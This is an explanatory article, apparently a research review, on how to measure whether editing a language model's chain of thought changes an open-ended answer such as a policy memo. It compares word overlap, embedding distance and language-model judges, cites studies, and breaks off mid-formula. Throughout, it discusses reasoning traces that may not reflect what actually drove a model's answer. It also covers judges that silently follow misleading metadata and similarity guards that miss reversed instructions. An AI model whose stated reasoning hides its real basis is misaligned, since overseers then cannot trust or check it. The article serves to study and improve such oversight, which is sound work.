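# How to score whether an edited chain of thought changed an open-ended answer

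## Why open-ended outputs make reasoning edits hard to score

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a large language model writes before its output. It usually works through a problem step by step in ordinary prose, and models that write one do better on many hard tasks. People can also inspect the trace. If a model recommends closing a hospital ward and its trace is mostly about infection rates, a reader will take infection rates to be the reason.

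That reading holds only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) separates faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct and consistent with one another. A model can follow a bad argument to its conclusion, which makes the trace faithful but invalid. It can also reach an answer some other way and write out a good argument anyway, so that the trace is valid but unfaithful. Reading the trace more closely won't distinguish these cases, so researchers edit the trace and check whether the output changes. This check is trivial when the output is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but for an essay, a memo or a plan, somebody first has to decide what counts as a change.

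### The intervention test

Given a prompt x, a model produces a reasoning trace r and an output y. The researcher edits r into a new trace r′, for instance by cutting off its second half or swapping a true premise for a false one. This edit is the intervention. The model then continues from r′ to a new output y′. The researcher computes a divergence score D(y, y′), a number or label for how far y′ differs from y. For short answers, D can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so its average over many runs is the share of answers that changed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reverses this coding, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

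A high D after an edit that should matter is evidence that the model was using its trace, but people usually expect more from a faithful trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. A trace is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing about the answer that the trace leaves out, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Editing the trace tests only necessity. Suppose the prompt contains a hint, and the model combines it with the written steps without mentioning it. Editing the steps would still change the answer, but it wouldn't reveal that the model used the hint. *LIFT* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a trace is faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. Under that definition, the edit test measures all of faithfulness.

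A low D is harder to interpret. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, applied seven kinds of edit to nine open-weight models trained to write long traces. The models mostly still reached the right answer, and they often explicitly pointed out the edit. When the researchers pasted an encyclopedia paragraph about slavery and the Constitution into a trace about a two-digit number, the model wrote that this was not its problem and returned to the arithmetic. The answer was still right, even though the edit had clearly affected what the model wrote next. Scorers should therefore check the text between the edit and the output before taking a low D as a sign that the trace didn't matter.

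### What multiple choice made easy

An influential early version of the test comes from a team at the AI company Anthropic. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks, sampled 100 traces for each question, and edited the traces in four ways:

- Truncation: they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at once.
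- Added mistakes: another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there.
- Paraphrase: a model with no access to the question reworded the opening of the trace, and the original model continued.
- Filler: they replaced the whole trace with strings of dots.

The truncation and added-mistake tests measured how often the model gave the same answer as before the edit. The paraphrase and filler tests measured accuracy, which requires a correct answer and so has no obvious counterpart for a policy memo.

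The model's reliance on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed its answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues also plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace remained, and summarized the result as the area above the curve, where 0 means the answer never changed. Truncation scored 0.44 on AQuA and 0.02 on the easiest science set, and added mistakes scored 0.52 and 0.07. Paraphrasing the trace left accuracy roughly unchanged on almost all tasks, which is evidence against the idea that the model hides useful information in its phrasing. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness.

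In one of their examples, the question is what share of a population owns at least four televisions, and the right answer is 7.2 percent. After the researchers insert a mistake, the model reasons its way to 6 percent, finds no such option, and picks 4.67 percent. (They say the model often picks the closest option in such cases, though here 7.2 was slightly closer.) D is 1 because the answer letter changed. Since the options were fixed before the experiment, nobody has to judge whether the new answer is the old one in different words.

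Many later papers keep a similar format. Von Recum and colleagues kept only mathematics problems whose answers a program can parse as numbers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) corrupts numbers in the trace and checks whether the final answer is still equivalent. With 20 percent of the numbers corrupted, the answer stayed equivalent in 61 percent of runs when the corruption came before the point where the model had formed its answer, and in 95 percent when it came after. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn the test into a training reward, using questions with a single correct answer. They criticize the older choice of r′ but not D, because deleting steps or inserting errors changes the information in the trace, and the answer may change for that reason alone. They shuffle the order of the steps instead.

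### Where matching breaks down

String matching starts to fail well before outputs reach essay length. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove outside information from the prompt and leave the trace unedited, but they also need to decide whether two answers match. They use a language model to do this, even though the questions are factual and short. *CorpusQA* (2026) also uses a language model, on the grounds that string matching cannot handle equivalent answers in different phrasings.

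Exact matching is useless for memos because D would be 1 nearly every time. Two memos that agree on every point will almost never match word for word. A model can also write different text from the same prompt without any edit, even under settings meant to remove randomness, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents.

*LIFT* and *CRoS* avoid generating y′ by measuring how much less probable the original answer becomes once the trace changes. For a one-word answer, this measures the change more finely than checking for a match. But many different essays could make the same points, so an edit that only made the model's tone more formal would also lower the probability of the original essay.

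Another approach is to ask open-ended questions whose answers almost always include a particular item. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein almost always appears. They then inserted a thought into the trace with an instruction to leave Einstein out, and scored only whether his name still appeared. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in over 99 percent of the unedited answers. When the inserted thought gave a blatantly hostile rationale, the item appeared in 26 percent of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and about 8 percent from each of two Qwen models. This is strong evidence about that one item, but the score doesn't cover the rest of the list, and most memos have no item that is so predictable.

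A graded score avoids the need for a landmark, but its averages are hard to interpret. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reverses the logic of a reasoning step, has a language model rate the similarity of the answers before and after the edit from 0 to 1, and subtracts that rating from 1 to get the divergence. On mathematical questions the mean divergence was 0.329, yet Khanzadeh classed only 20 percent of the answers as failing to respond to a contradictory edit. (The paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, so these figures are uncertain.) Unlike an average of 0-or-1 matches, a mean divergence near 0.3 could come from a reversed recommendation in three memos out of ten or from a few changed adjectives in all ten.

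### Style, substance and the clinic memo

A substantive edit changes what the output recommends, decides or asserts. A stylistic edit changes wording, length, order, tone or format without changing any of these. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) draws roughly the same line in a prompt for comparing texts, with instructions to ignore tone, level of detail, connotation, emphasis and order. Under the same prompt, two texts count as equivalent even when one contains only part of the other's information. That seems too lenient for scoring an edit, since a plan that drops one of its requirements has changed in substance. It is debatable whether other differences, such as added hedging, are substantive.

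The new output can be a near copy or a rewording of the original, and either can keep the original decision or reverse it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) builds a test set from these four cases, and *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) gives prompts that make a language model write all four kinds of variant for a political opinion.

The table below applies the grid to an invented memo to a city council. The last column gives the lexical overlap with the original, measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Capitalization and punctuation are ignored. The original has 16 distinct words.

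| Version (all invented) | Text | Shared words / all distinct words | Lexical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The council should keep the clinic open through 2028. It should fund the clinic from reserves. It should require quarterly staffing reviews. | 16 / 16 | 1.00 |
| Near copy, same decision | The council should keep the clinic open through 2028. It should pay for the clinic from reserves. It should require quarterly staffing reviews. | 15 / 18 | 0.83 |
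| Near copy, opposite decision | The council should not keep the clinic open through 2028. It should not fund the clinic from reserves. It should not require quarterly staffing reviews. | 16 / 17 | 0.94 |
| Rewording, same decision | Members ought to maintain services at this health center until the end of 2028. They ought to cover its costs with savings. They ought to demand a check on staff numbers every three months. | 2 / 43 | 0.05 |
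| Rewording, opposite decision | Members ought to shut this health center before the end of 2028. They ought to spend no savings there. They ought to reject any plan to check staff numbers every three months. | 2 / 40 | 0.05 |

The memo that reverses all three decisions has the highest overlap of the four variants, higher even than the memo that only changes "fund" to "pay for", because "not" counts as a single new word however often it appears. The other two variants are rewordings that share only "the" and "2028" with the original. Their scores are the same to two decimals, although one keeps the clinic open and the other closes it.

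If D were one minus lexical overlap, the near copy with the opposite decision would score 0.06, and the rewording with the same decision would score 0.95. Any cutoff low enough to flag the reversed near copy would also flag both memos whose decisions did not change.

Invented examples are easy to rig, but Frias found much the same pattern in a larger set of short instructions, where a natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with its original and a faithful full rewrite about 0.06. Grammar is part of the reason, since people can negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word but must replace most of the words to restate it in fresh language. The set has only 80 pairs, mostly software and clinical instructions, so the exact figures may not apply to memos.

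Near copies may also be less common in intervention experiments than in Frias's material. A model that continues from an edited trace writes a new memo, which will often be worded differently whether or not the decision changed. For the two reworded clinic memos, overlap carries almost no information about the decision.

Researchers have three main ways to get a more useful D. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors that an encoder model produces from the two texts. A judge is a language model that reads both outputs and classifies or rates the difference between them, as in Khanzadeh's audit. Extraction reduces each output to a decision, a stance or a list of atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and compares those. The check for Einstein's name is a simple case of extraction.

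## Embedding distance: comparing whole texts as vectors

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding distance scores an edit by the angle between the vectors of the old and new outputs.

### The case for it

Embedding distance takes little compute, and many encoders are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It is also repeatable, because a fixed encoder gives the same text essentially the same vector every time. The score is continuous, so it can register a partial change in a memo. Researchers don't have to list the memo's possible decisions in advance, which helps when an edit changes something they didn't anticipate. Because every output becomes a point in the same space, they can also compare groups of outputs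 statistically, for instance with a permutation test.

Cosine similarity also agrees fairly well with human judgments. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested eight recent encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cosine similarity had an average correlation of about 0.87 with the ratings. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) used data in which people had chosen between two summaries of the same post. With the best encoder, the summary whose vector was closer to the post's was the one people chose 71 percent of the time. The best of four older measures, which count shared words or characters, matched the human choice 61 percent of the time.

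Some research on reasoning traces already uses embeddings. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) resample single sentences of a trace and use cosine similarity to decide whether the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) compares its own method of rewriting whole traces with summarization. Its rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 with the originals, against 0.889 for summaries, which it takes as a sign that more of the meaning survived. Most of the 31 people it surveyed also judged the information in the rewritten traces comparable to that in the originals. None of these papers uses embeddings to score outputs, but applying the method to memos instead of traces would require little change.

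### From text to score

The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and drops any tokens beyond its maximum length. It then computes a vector for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account. Pooling reduces these to one vector for the whole text. Some encoders average all the token vectors (mean pooling). Others keep only the vector of a special start token or of the last token, which incorporates information from the rest of the text through attention.

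For two pooled vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and D is one minus this value. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold, a cosine below which the output counts as changed.

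Distance thresholds don't carry over from one encoder to another. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) encoded the sentences of two corpora with three popular encoders and measured the average distance between sentences. The average settled at around 0.2 for one encoder, 0.6 for another and 0.8 for the third. A distance of 0.2 is therefore about average for two arbitrary sentences under the first encoder, but a sign of close similarity under the third.

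One way around this is to take the threshold from the data. *Thought Anchors* uses a cutoff of 0.8 because that was the median similarity among its sentence pairs, and *Thought Branches* also uses the median. A median cutoff is reasonable for selecting the less similar half of a set of resampled sentences, but it would be useless for scoring outputs because it would count half the memos as changed in every experiment.

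### How a changed sentence gets lost

The encoder in *Thought Anchors* reads at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. That is enough for one sentence of a trace but not for a two-page memo. If two memos differ only after the cutoff, D will be exactly 0 even if the final recommendation has flipped. This problem is easy to avoid by counting tokens before encoding and using an encoder with a higher limit for long texts. Some accept 8,192 tokens.

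Pooling is harder to get around. Gao and colleagues model a text's vector as the equal-weight average of its sentence vectors, each scaled to length 1. Let C_pair be the average distance between two sentences of the text, and C_mean the average distance between a sentence and the text as a whole. For a text of k sentences, they prove that

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) C_pair)

so the more varied the sentences, the less the text's vector resembles any one of them. With 20 sentences at an average distance of 0.5 from one another, the text sits about 0.28 away from its own sentences. Real encoders process the text as a whole and don't average separate sentences, so they checked the relationship on real ten-sentence texts. The two distances rose together closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

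The same simplification gives the effect of changing one sentence. Suppose every two sentences in an essay have cosine s. An intervention replaces one sentence with a new one, which has cosine a with the sentence it replaced and cosine s with all the others. Working through the averages gives

D = (1 − a) / (k + k(k − 1)s)

If s and a are both 0.5, the new sentence is as far from the old one as from any other sentence in the essay. D is then 0.083 for a three-sentence memo and 0.0024 for a 20-sentence essay. These values are rough because the formula ignores the effect of context on each sentence. But they imply that a researcher would have to find a change in the third decimal place among all the other differences between two separately written essays.

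Embedding models don't weight all sentences equally. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents, or removed sentences, at the beginning, middle or end. Changes at the beginning moved the vector most. Removing half the sentences from the middle still left a median similarity of 95 percent. The pattern persisted after the researchers shuffled the sentences, which suggests that it comes from the encoders and not just from writers' tendency to put their main point first.

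Longer documents show the same bias. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's vector with each article's vector. The document's vector best represented whichever article came first. This held for an encoder with mean pooling and for one that uses the start token, though the gap was smaller in English than in most of the other languages. For the start-token encoder, they traced part of the bias to attention that favors early tokens, which they could even out without retraining.

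Reversing a memo's recommendation therefore tends to produce a larger D when the recommendation opens the text than when it closes it. Moving an unchanged recommendation from the end to the start can also raise D, although order is a matter of style.

Encoding the memo one sentence at a time would avoid both the averaging and the position bias. But even for single sentences, cosine similarity is often a poor guide to whether two texts state the same decision.

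### Wording and decisions in Frias's audit

Frias audited checks that decide whether two texts mean the same thing by comparing their cosine similarity to a fixed cutoff. Developers use such checks to remove duplicate documents, reuse stored answers, and detect when an AI agent's rewriting has altered an instruction.

The audit starts from the clinic memo, where a reversal changes fewer words than a restatement. Weakening "must" to "should" or changing a quantity is an equally small edit. A score that is sensitive to wording will therefore tend to rank any of these changes as closer to the original than a faithful restatement.

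Frias matched lexical overlap within the four-way test set to separate the effects of wording and decision. Each of the 20 original instructions has two closely worded variants, which share about the same number of words with it, and two distantly worded variants, which are matched in the same way. Within each pair, any difference in cosine between the same decision and its opposite must therefore come from something other than the number of shared words.

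The results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of texts with the same decision has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions. A value of 1 means that the cosine always ranks the two pairs correctly, 0.5 means that it does no better than chance, and 0 means that it always ranks them backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen cutoff can't explain a low value.

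Across nine encoder configurations built from seven models, cosine separated close from distant wording with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000, but it separated the same decision from the opposite one with an AUROC of 0.440 to 0.815. The wording figures are near-perfect partly because the close and distant variants differed greatly in overlap. When Frias compared pairs with smaller differences in overlap, AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, though every configuration still tracked wording and only some tracked decisions.

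Fixed cutoffs added to the problem. Frias tested five already in use, from 0.30 to 0.95, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unchanged decisions that pass and the share of reversed decisions that get flagged. The median was 0.525 and the best result was 0.700, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One reason for the low scores is that the best cutoffs for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale.

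Frias also tested one deployed system end to end. The system's guard flags a rewritten instruction when its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60. The guard flagged none of the 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants reporting chest tightness, and had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. If that sentence were in the 20-sentence essay described above, the formula would give a D of about 0.0002.

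The guard also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, but only because it never flagged anything. Even the most heavily altered instruction scored 0.832, above the cutoff. A stricter cutoff would barely have helped, since balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.58, even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test answers.

The next table breaks down the result by kind of change. AUROC here is the probability that a faithful rewrite has a higher cosine similarity to its original than an altered instruction does. The second set was written in a separate session with no access to the first set or the code.

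| Change to the instruction | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Embedding distance performed close to chance on negation, its most notorious weakness, and far worse on weakened obligations. In the first set, every text with a weakened obligation scored closer to the original than any faithful rewrite did. That set had only 5 faithful rewrites and the other had 10, so the exact figures are unreliable. The result is still worrying for anyone scoring memos, because an edited trace could easily turn a firm recommendation into a tentative one.

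Frias then tried three repairs. One kept the guard's method but used the encoder that did best in the audit. It scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, where chance is 0.5. Another, a model that used both cosine and lexical overlap, scored 0.750 and then 0.533. Frias had predicted that this repair would pass. The third, a natural language inference model, reads two texts together and classifies whether one supports or contradicts the other. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533 on the second.

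The correction for overlap probably failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites overlapped with their originals by 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and by 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A research team that tuned and tested such a correction only on its own examples would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

### What encoders can do at matched wording

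Embeddings may still be able to represent a reversal. Much of the evidence that they can't comes from test sets in which the reversals are worded much like the original and the restatements are worded very differently. When Frias arranged the balanced corpus this way, AUROC for decisions was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder configuration and task, and no higher than 0.040 in the rest. The same configurations scored 0.440 to 0.815 on the balanced comparison.

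This effect also misled Frias at first. In a comparison without matching overlap, reversals moved the vector less than restatements in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, and this result was briefly a headline claim. With overlap matched, reversals moved the vector more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The best encoders did well on the hardest version of the task, telling a reversal from a paraphrase when both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original. Across the two tasks, the strongest two configurations reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The uncertainty is large because each cell has only ten pairs, and the 95 percent interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labeled the corpus, and one model generated all of it. But 8 of the 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly better than chance, so the deployed guard's failure reflects its encoder as well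 as the method.

Cao's experiments support the same conclusion. Cao used a program to negate one sentence of each human-rated pair, then checked whether the encoder placed the original closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the partner closer 77 percent of the time. When people had rated them as roughly equivalent, with some differences, the encoders did so about half the time. When the partner was on another topic, the encoders almost always placed the negation closer, but that isn't obviously an error, because a sentence and its negation share a topic. The human ratings also depend heavily on topic, so an encoder whose scores have a 0.87 correlation with them could still miss many reversed decisions.

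In one of Cao's examples, the original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the near-paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct words. Eight of nine encoders still placed the original closer to its simple negation than to the near-paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

Cao also proposed a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the vector dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On a harder benchmark that mixes negations with antonyms (guessing gets a third of the questions right), weights learned from 200 of the benchmark's own examples raised average accuracy from 59 to 74 percent, while weights learned from simple negations added only about 2 points. As with Frias's repairs, the gain depended heavily on training examples that resembled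 the test.

How far these results apply to an intervention experiment depends on how the model rewrites its output. If it writes each memo from scratch, lexical overlap will be low throughout, and a strong encoder has a reasonable chance of working. If it sometimes rewrites the memo and sometimes copies the old one with a few words changed, the experiment will be more like the unmatched corpus. Researchers can check which case applies by computing lexical overlap for their own pairs, which takes minutes.

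### Training an encoder to follow facts

The fault may lie in what encoders learn, in which case different training might fix it. Adeola (2026) tested this in *Focus On Facts* with 83,263 triplets drawn from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic problems. Each triplet has an original, a rewrite that keeps all the facts in a different style, and a near copy with one fact altered, with both variants generated by a language model. In one triplet, the original sentence describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, the rewrite says the same thing in more words, and the near copy changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium".

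Before the extra training, the encoder placed the altered near copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58 percent of 8,327 held-out triplets. The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the near copies and 0.827 for the rewrites. Adeola then trained the encoder to rank the rewrite above the near copy. The share of triplets in which the rewrite was closer rose from 0.42 to 29.37 percent, a large improvement, but the encoder still got most triplets wrong.

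After training, the average cosine is 0.982 for rewrites and 0.950 for near copies. These averages are in the right order even though most individual triplets are not, because a minority of triplets with large margins pulls the mean up. Reporting only mean distances would have hidden the errors in individual triplets.

Training also had costs:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful rewrite placed closer than altered near copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
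| Average cosine between versions of a text in different styles | 0.791 | 0.956 |
| Share of nearest neighbors with the same content, in a pool of mixed styles | 98.84% | 88.36% |
| Accuracy at classifying entailment, contradiction or neither from the vectors | 71% | 53% |
| Correlation with expert ratings of whether a summary is consistent with its source | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The drop on summaries occurs partly because the trained encoder penalizes omissions. Experts gave one summary of a football story full marks for consistency, but its cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out details. This might be an advantage for scoring an intervention, since dropped requirements should count. A more serious problem is that the cosine rose from 0.41 to 0.89 for a summary that attached false claims to the right names, apparently because it mentioned so many of the people and places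 in the article. Two memos about the same council, clinic and budget will also share most of their names, so their similarity could be overstated in the same way.

The 99.58 percent figure comes from an unmatched design of the kind that misled Frias. The near copies keep the original's wording and its length of about 116 words, while the rewrites average 574 words. Before training, the encoder's margin against the rewrite grew as the rewrite got longer. The margin was still clearly negative for the least expanded quarter, but even those rewrites could be more than three times as long as the original. So the figure shows how strongly wording and length can outweigh one altered fact, but it doesn't show that the encoder failed to represent that fact. Adeola acknowledges the problem and suggests length-matched rewrites for future versions.

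### Style in longer texts

Adeola's table also roughly shows how much style alone can move a vector. Before the extra training, versions of the same text in different styles had an average cosine of 0.79, or a D of about 0.21. Under the same encoder, the near copies with an altered fact had a D of less than 0.01. The gap is very large, though the comparison is loose because the texts came from different datasets.

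Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, compared how style and topic affect the spread of embedding vectors. They used two French works: Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retells one incident on a bus in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one style. They had GPT-4o retell Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's many styles, then measured how widely each group's vectors spread under 12 encoders. Varying the topic generally spread the vectors more than varying the style. With the bus story held fixed, varied styles spread the vectors more than a single style did under 8 of the 12 encoders in French, but only 5 of the 12 in English.

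*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) uses 1,248 literary texts and 13 encoders, and includes imitations of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar by three language models. Differences in features such as letter frequencies and the density of names correlated weakly with differences in spread, with coefficients up to about 0.2. The correlations persisted in the imitations, which all retell the same bus journey. Both studies mostly measured spread after compressing the vectors to two dimensions, and neither used texts as long as a full report. They support the claims that style affects embeddings and that the effect varies by encoder, but they can't be used to work out how much of a particular D comes from style.

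*SAGE* tests encoders on texts of realistic length, including news stories, legislation and biomedical articles averaging about 4,200 words. One of its tests asks whether a document stays closer to a superficially altered copy than to its summary, and closer to its summary than to a copy with altered meaning. Five commercial encoders scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1. These low scores are weak evidence about style because the edits were unusual. The main text mentions negation, but the appendix lists only shuffled sentences and shuffled words as changes of meaning. Shuffling a memo's sentences makes it harder to read but mostly preserves its recommendations, so an encoder that keeps the shuffled copy close is arguably right for this purpose. The superficial edits were random capitals, deleted characters and digits in place of letters, and a language model's memos don't usually differ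 in these ways.

Another test in *SAGE* is more relevant to plans and reports. Goel and colleagues inserted filler into documents or removed parts of them, then checked whether similarity fell in proportion to the change, as defined by a simple formula. The Jaccard index scored 0.905 on this test and the best encoder 0.794. By the formula, removing half a text should lower similarity to about 0.67, whereas Lee and colleagues found a similarity of 0.95 after removing half the sentences from the middle. Other formulas would be defensible, but a researcher who wants to know how much of a plan disappeared after an edit may do better by counting words.

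### Back to the clinic memo

Among the four clinic memos, the reversed near copy and the faithful rewording are the purest case of the unmatched comparison. Frias's and Adeola's results suggest that most encoders would place the reversed memo closer to the original, though only encoding the memos would settle it. A threshold that flagged the reversed memo would then flag the faithful rewording as well.

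The two rewordings are a fairer test because they overlap equally with the original. A good encoder might still tell them apart, because it has learned that "maintain services" is close to "keep open" and that "shut" is not. Embeddings can therefore detect a difference in meaning that word counts miss, provided the researcher has first checked the encoder on pairs with matched wording.

The invented memo is also an unusually favorable case for embedding distance, because all three of its sentences change. In a real memo of 40 sentences, the edit might reverse only the recommendation and leave the clinic's history, the budget figures and the staffing data unchanged. Or it might only soften "should keep the clinic open" to "could consider keeping the clinic open". Either change could leave D small, so a small D would be no reason to think that the recommendation had survived. A change of tone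 or order could make D large, so someone would have to read the two memos to interpret it. Likewise, a statistical test on many outputs can show that the edit changed the memos, but someone still has to find out whether the council got different advice.

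## Language-model judges: asking a model whether two outputs differ

Another language model can act as a judge and compare the two memos. It receives the original memo, the memo written after the edit and a question about the pair, and returns a score or a label. Because it processes both memos together, it can match the sentence about the clinic in one with its counterpart in the other. An encoder cannot do this because it turns each memo into a vector separately.

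### The case for a judge

Judges respond strongly to negation, which encoders handled poorly. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, which were 1 to 19 sentences long, and had seven models rate the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. They inserted "not", changed a name, or replaced "and" with "or" or the reverse. When the passage was a single sentence, the judges' mean scores for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 to 52. All seven judges scored negation lower on average than the other two changes. But every negation used the word "not", so the judges may have been reacting to the word itself rather than to its effect on the sentence.

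Judges can also follow an instruction to ignore wording. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of computer incident logs, checked its judges with two altered versions of each reference summary. Versions that kept the meaning but changed the wording and structure scored 0.99 on average, while versions that changed the meaning but kept similar wording and structure scored 0.17. The encoders that Adeola and Frias tested tended to rank such versions in the opposite order. The check was fairly easy, though, because the changes in meaning affected the substance of the whole summary, not just one recommendation.

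A judge and an embedding score can also disagree on very short texts. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) lists the cases where its judge and embedding score disagreed most. The judge gave "Pythia" full marks as a match for "Oracle of Delphi", while the embedding score was middling. For "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing", which share a word but not a topic, the judge gave the lowest mark, while the embedding score was fairly high.

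Another advantage is that a judge can explain its verdict. If it reports that the new memo makes staffing reviews optional, a researcher can check that in seconds, whereas a cosine of 0.96 doesn't identify any particular difference to check. The explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict, for the same reason that a reasoning trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cite earlier work in which judges followed misleading metadata and never acknowledged it. But a researcher can still check the stated difference against the two memos.

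Using a judge instead of an encoder can change a study's results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared model-written rationales for Romanian laws with the official ones. The judge's closeness ratings had a correlation of −0.04 with the encoder's cosine similarity scores and 0.42 with a simple count of shared words. The judge and the encoder were therefore not measuring the same thing, though these correlations don't establish that the judge was right.

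### Four questions

Researchers ask judges four different questions about a pair of texts, and the answers are not interchangeable.

Asking the judge **how similar the two outputs are** gives a graded score, but it has the same dilution problem as embedding distance. Aksoy and colleagues tested passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 percent of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for only 16 percent. A high score doesn't mean that the judge missed the negation. In a 19-sentence passage, 18 sentences are unchanged, so 95 is a reasonable score for overall similarity, but that isn't what an intervention experiment needs to measure.

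The scale is also less continuous than it looks. 78 percent of GPT-4o's scores fell at the boundaries of the four bands in the scoring instructions. Another judge, Gemma 4, gave negated passages a mean score of 81 with the bands, 91 without them, and 64 under a replacement rubric that reserves its top level for completely equivalent texts. Even under this rubric, Gemma put 75 percent of the passages with an "and"/"or" swap in the top level. Some of those swaps are harmless, but in a plan that requires an audit and a public hearing, changing "and" to "or" would remove a requirement.

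**Are they equivalent?** The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) is typical of this yes-or-no question. It tells the judge to analyze meaning and not just wording, give a short reason, and then answer. A candidate text fails if it changes the meaning, contradicts the reference, or adds or removes critical information. In one of the prompt's examples, "She bought a car yesterday" fails to match a sentence in which the car is red. For a long memo, the verdict depends almost entirely on how each judge interprets "critical".

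**What kind of difference is there?** The judge sorts differences into categories that the researcher has defined. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares answers about driving scenes, has the judge first decide whether two answers are about the same thing, and only then whether they agree. This would separate a memo that reverses its advice on the clinic from one that discusses parking instead. A researcher can also have a judge classify each memo's decision on its own and compare the labels, which is a form of extraction.

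Defining the categories seems to help. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) told its judges which differences matter for each type of task. The judges' labels had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the majority view of 11 people, which was higher than general-purpose diversity measures achieved.

Asking a judge which of two memos is better is a poor way to detect a substantive change, although much of the research on judges concerns this question because developers use judges to rank models. If the edit leads the model to write the same advice in bullet points, a judge may well prefer the new memo. If the edit reverses the advice and both memos argue their case well, a judge could reasonably call it a tie. Averaging over many memos doesn't fix this, because an edit that reversed every recommendation could still result in the judge preferring the new versions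 half the time.

### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh's audit asks the similarity question, with GPT-4o as the agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The framework allows for several kinds of contradictory edit, but the experiments only flip the logic of the first reasoning step. The agent then writes new later steps and a new answer a*, and the judge rates its similarity S to the original answer a. The divergence score is

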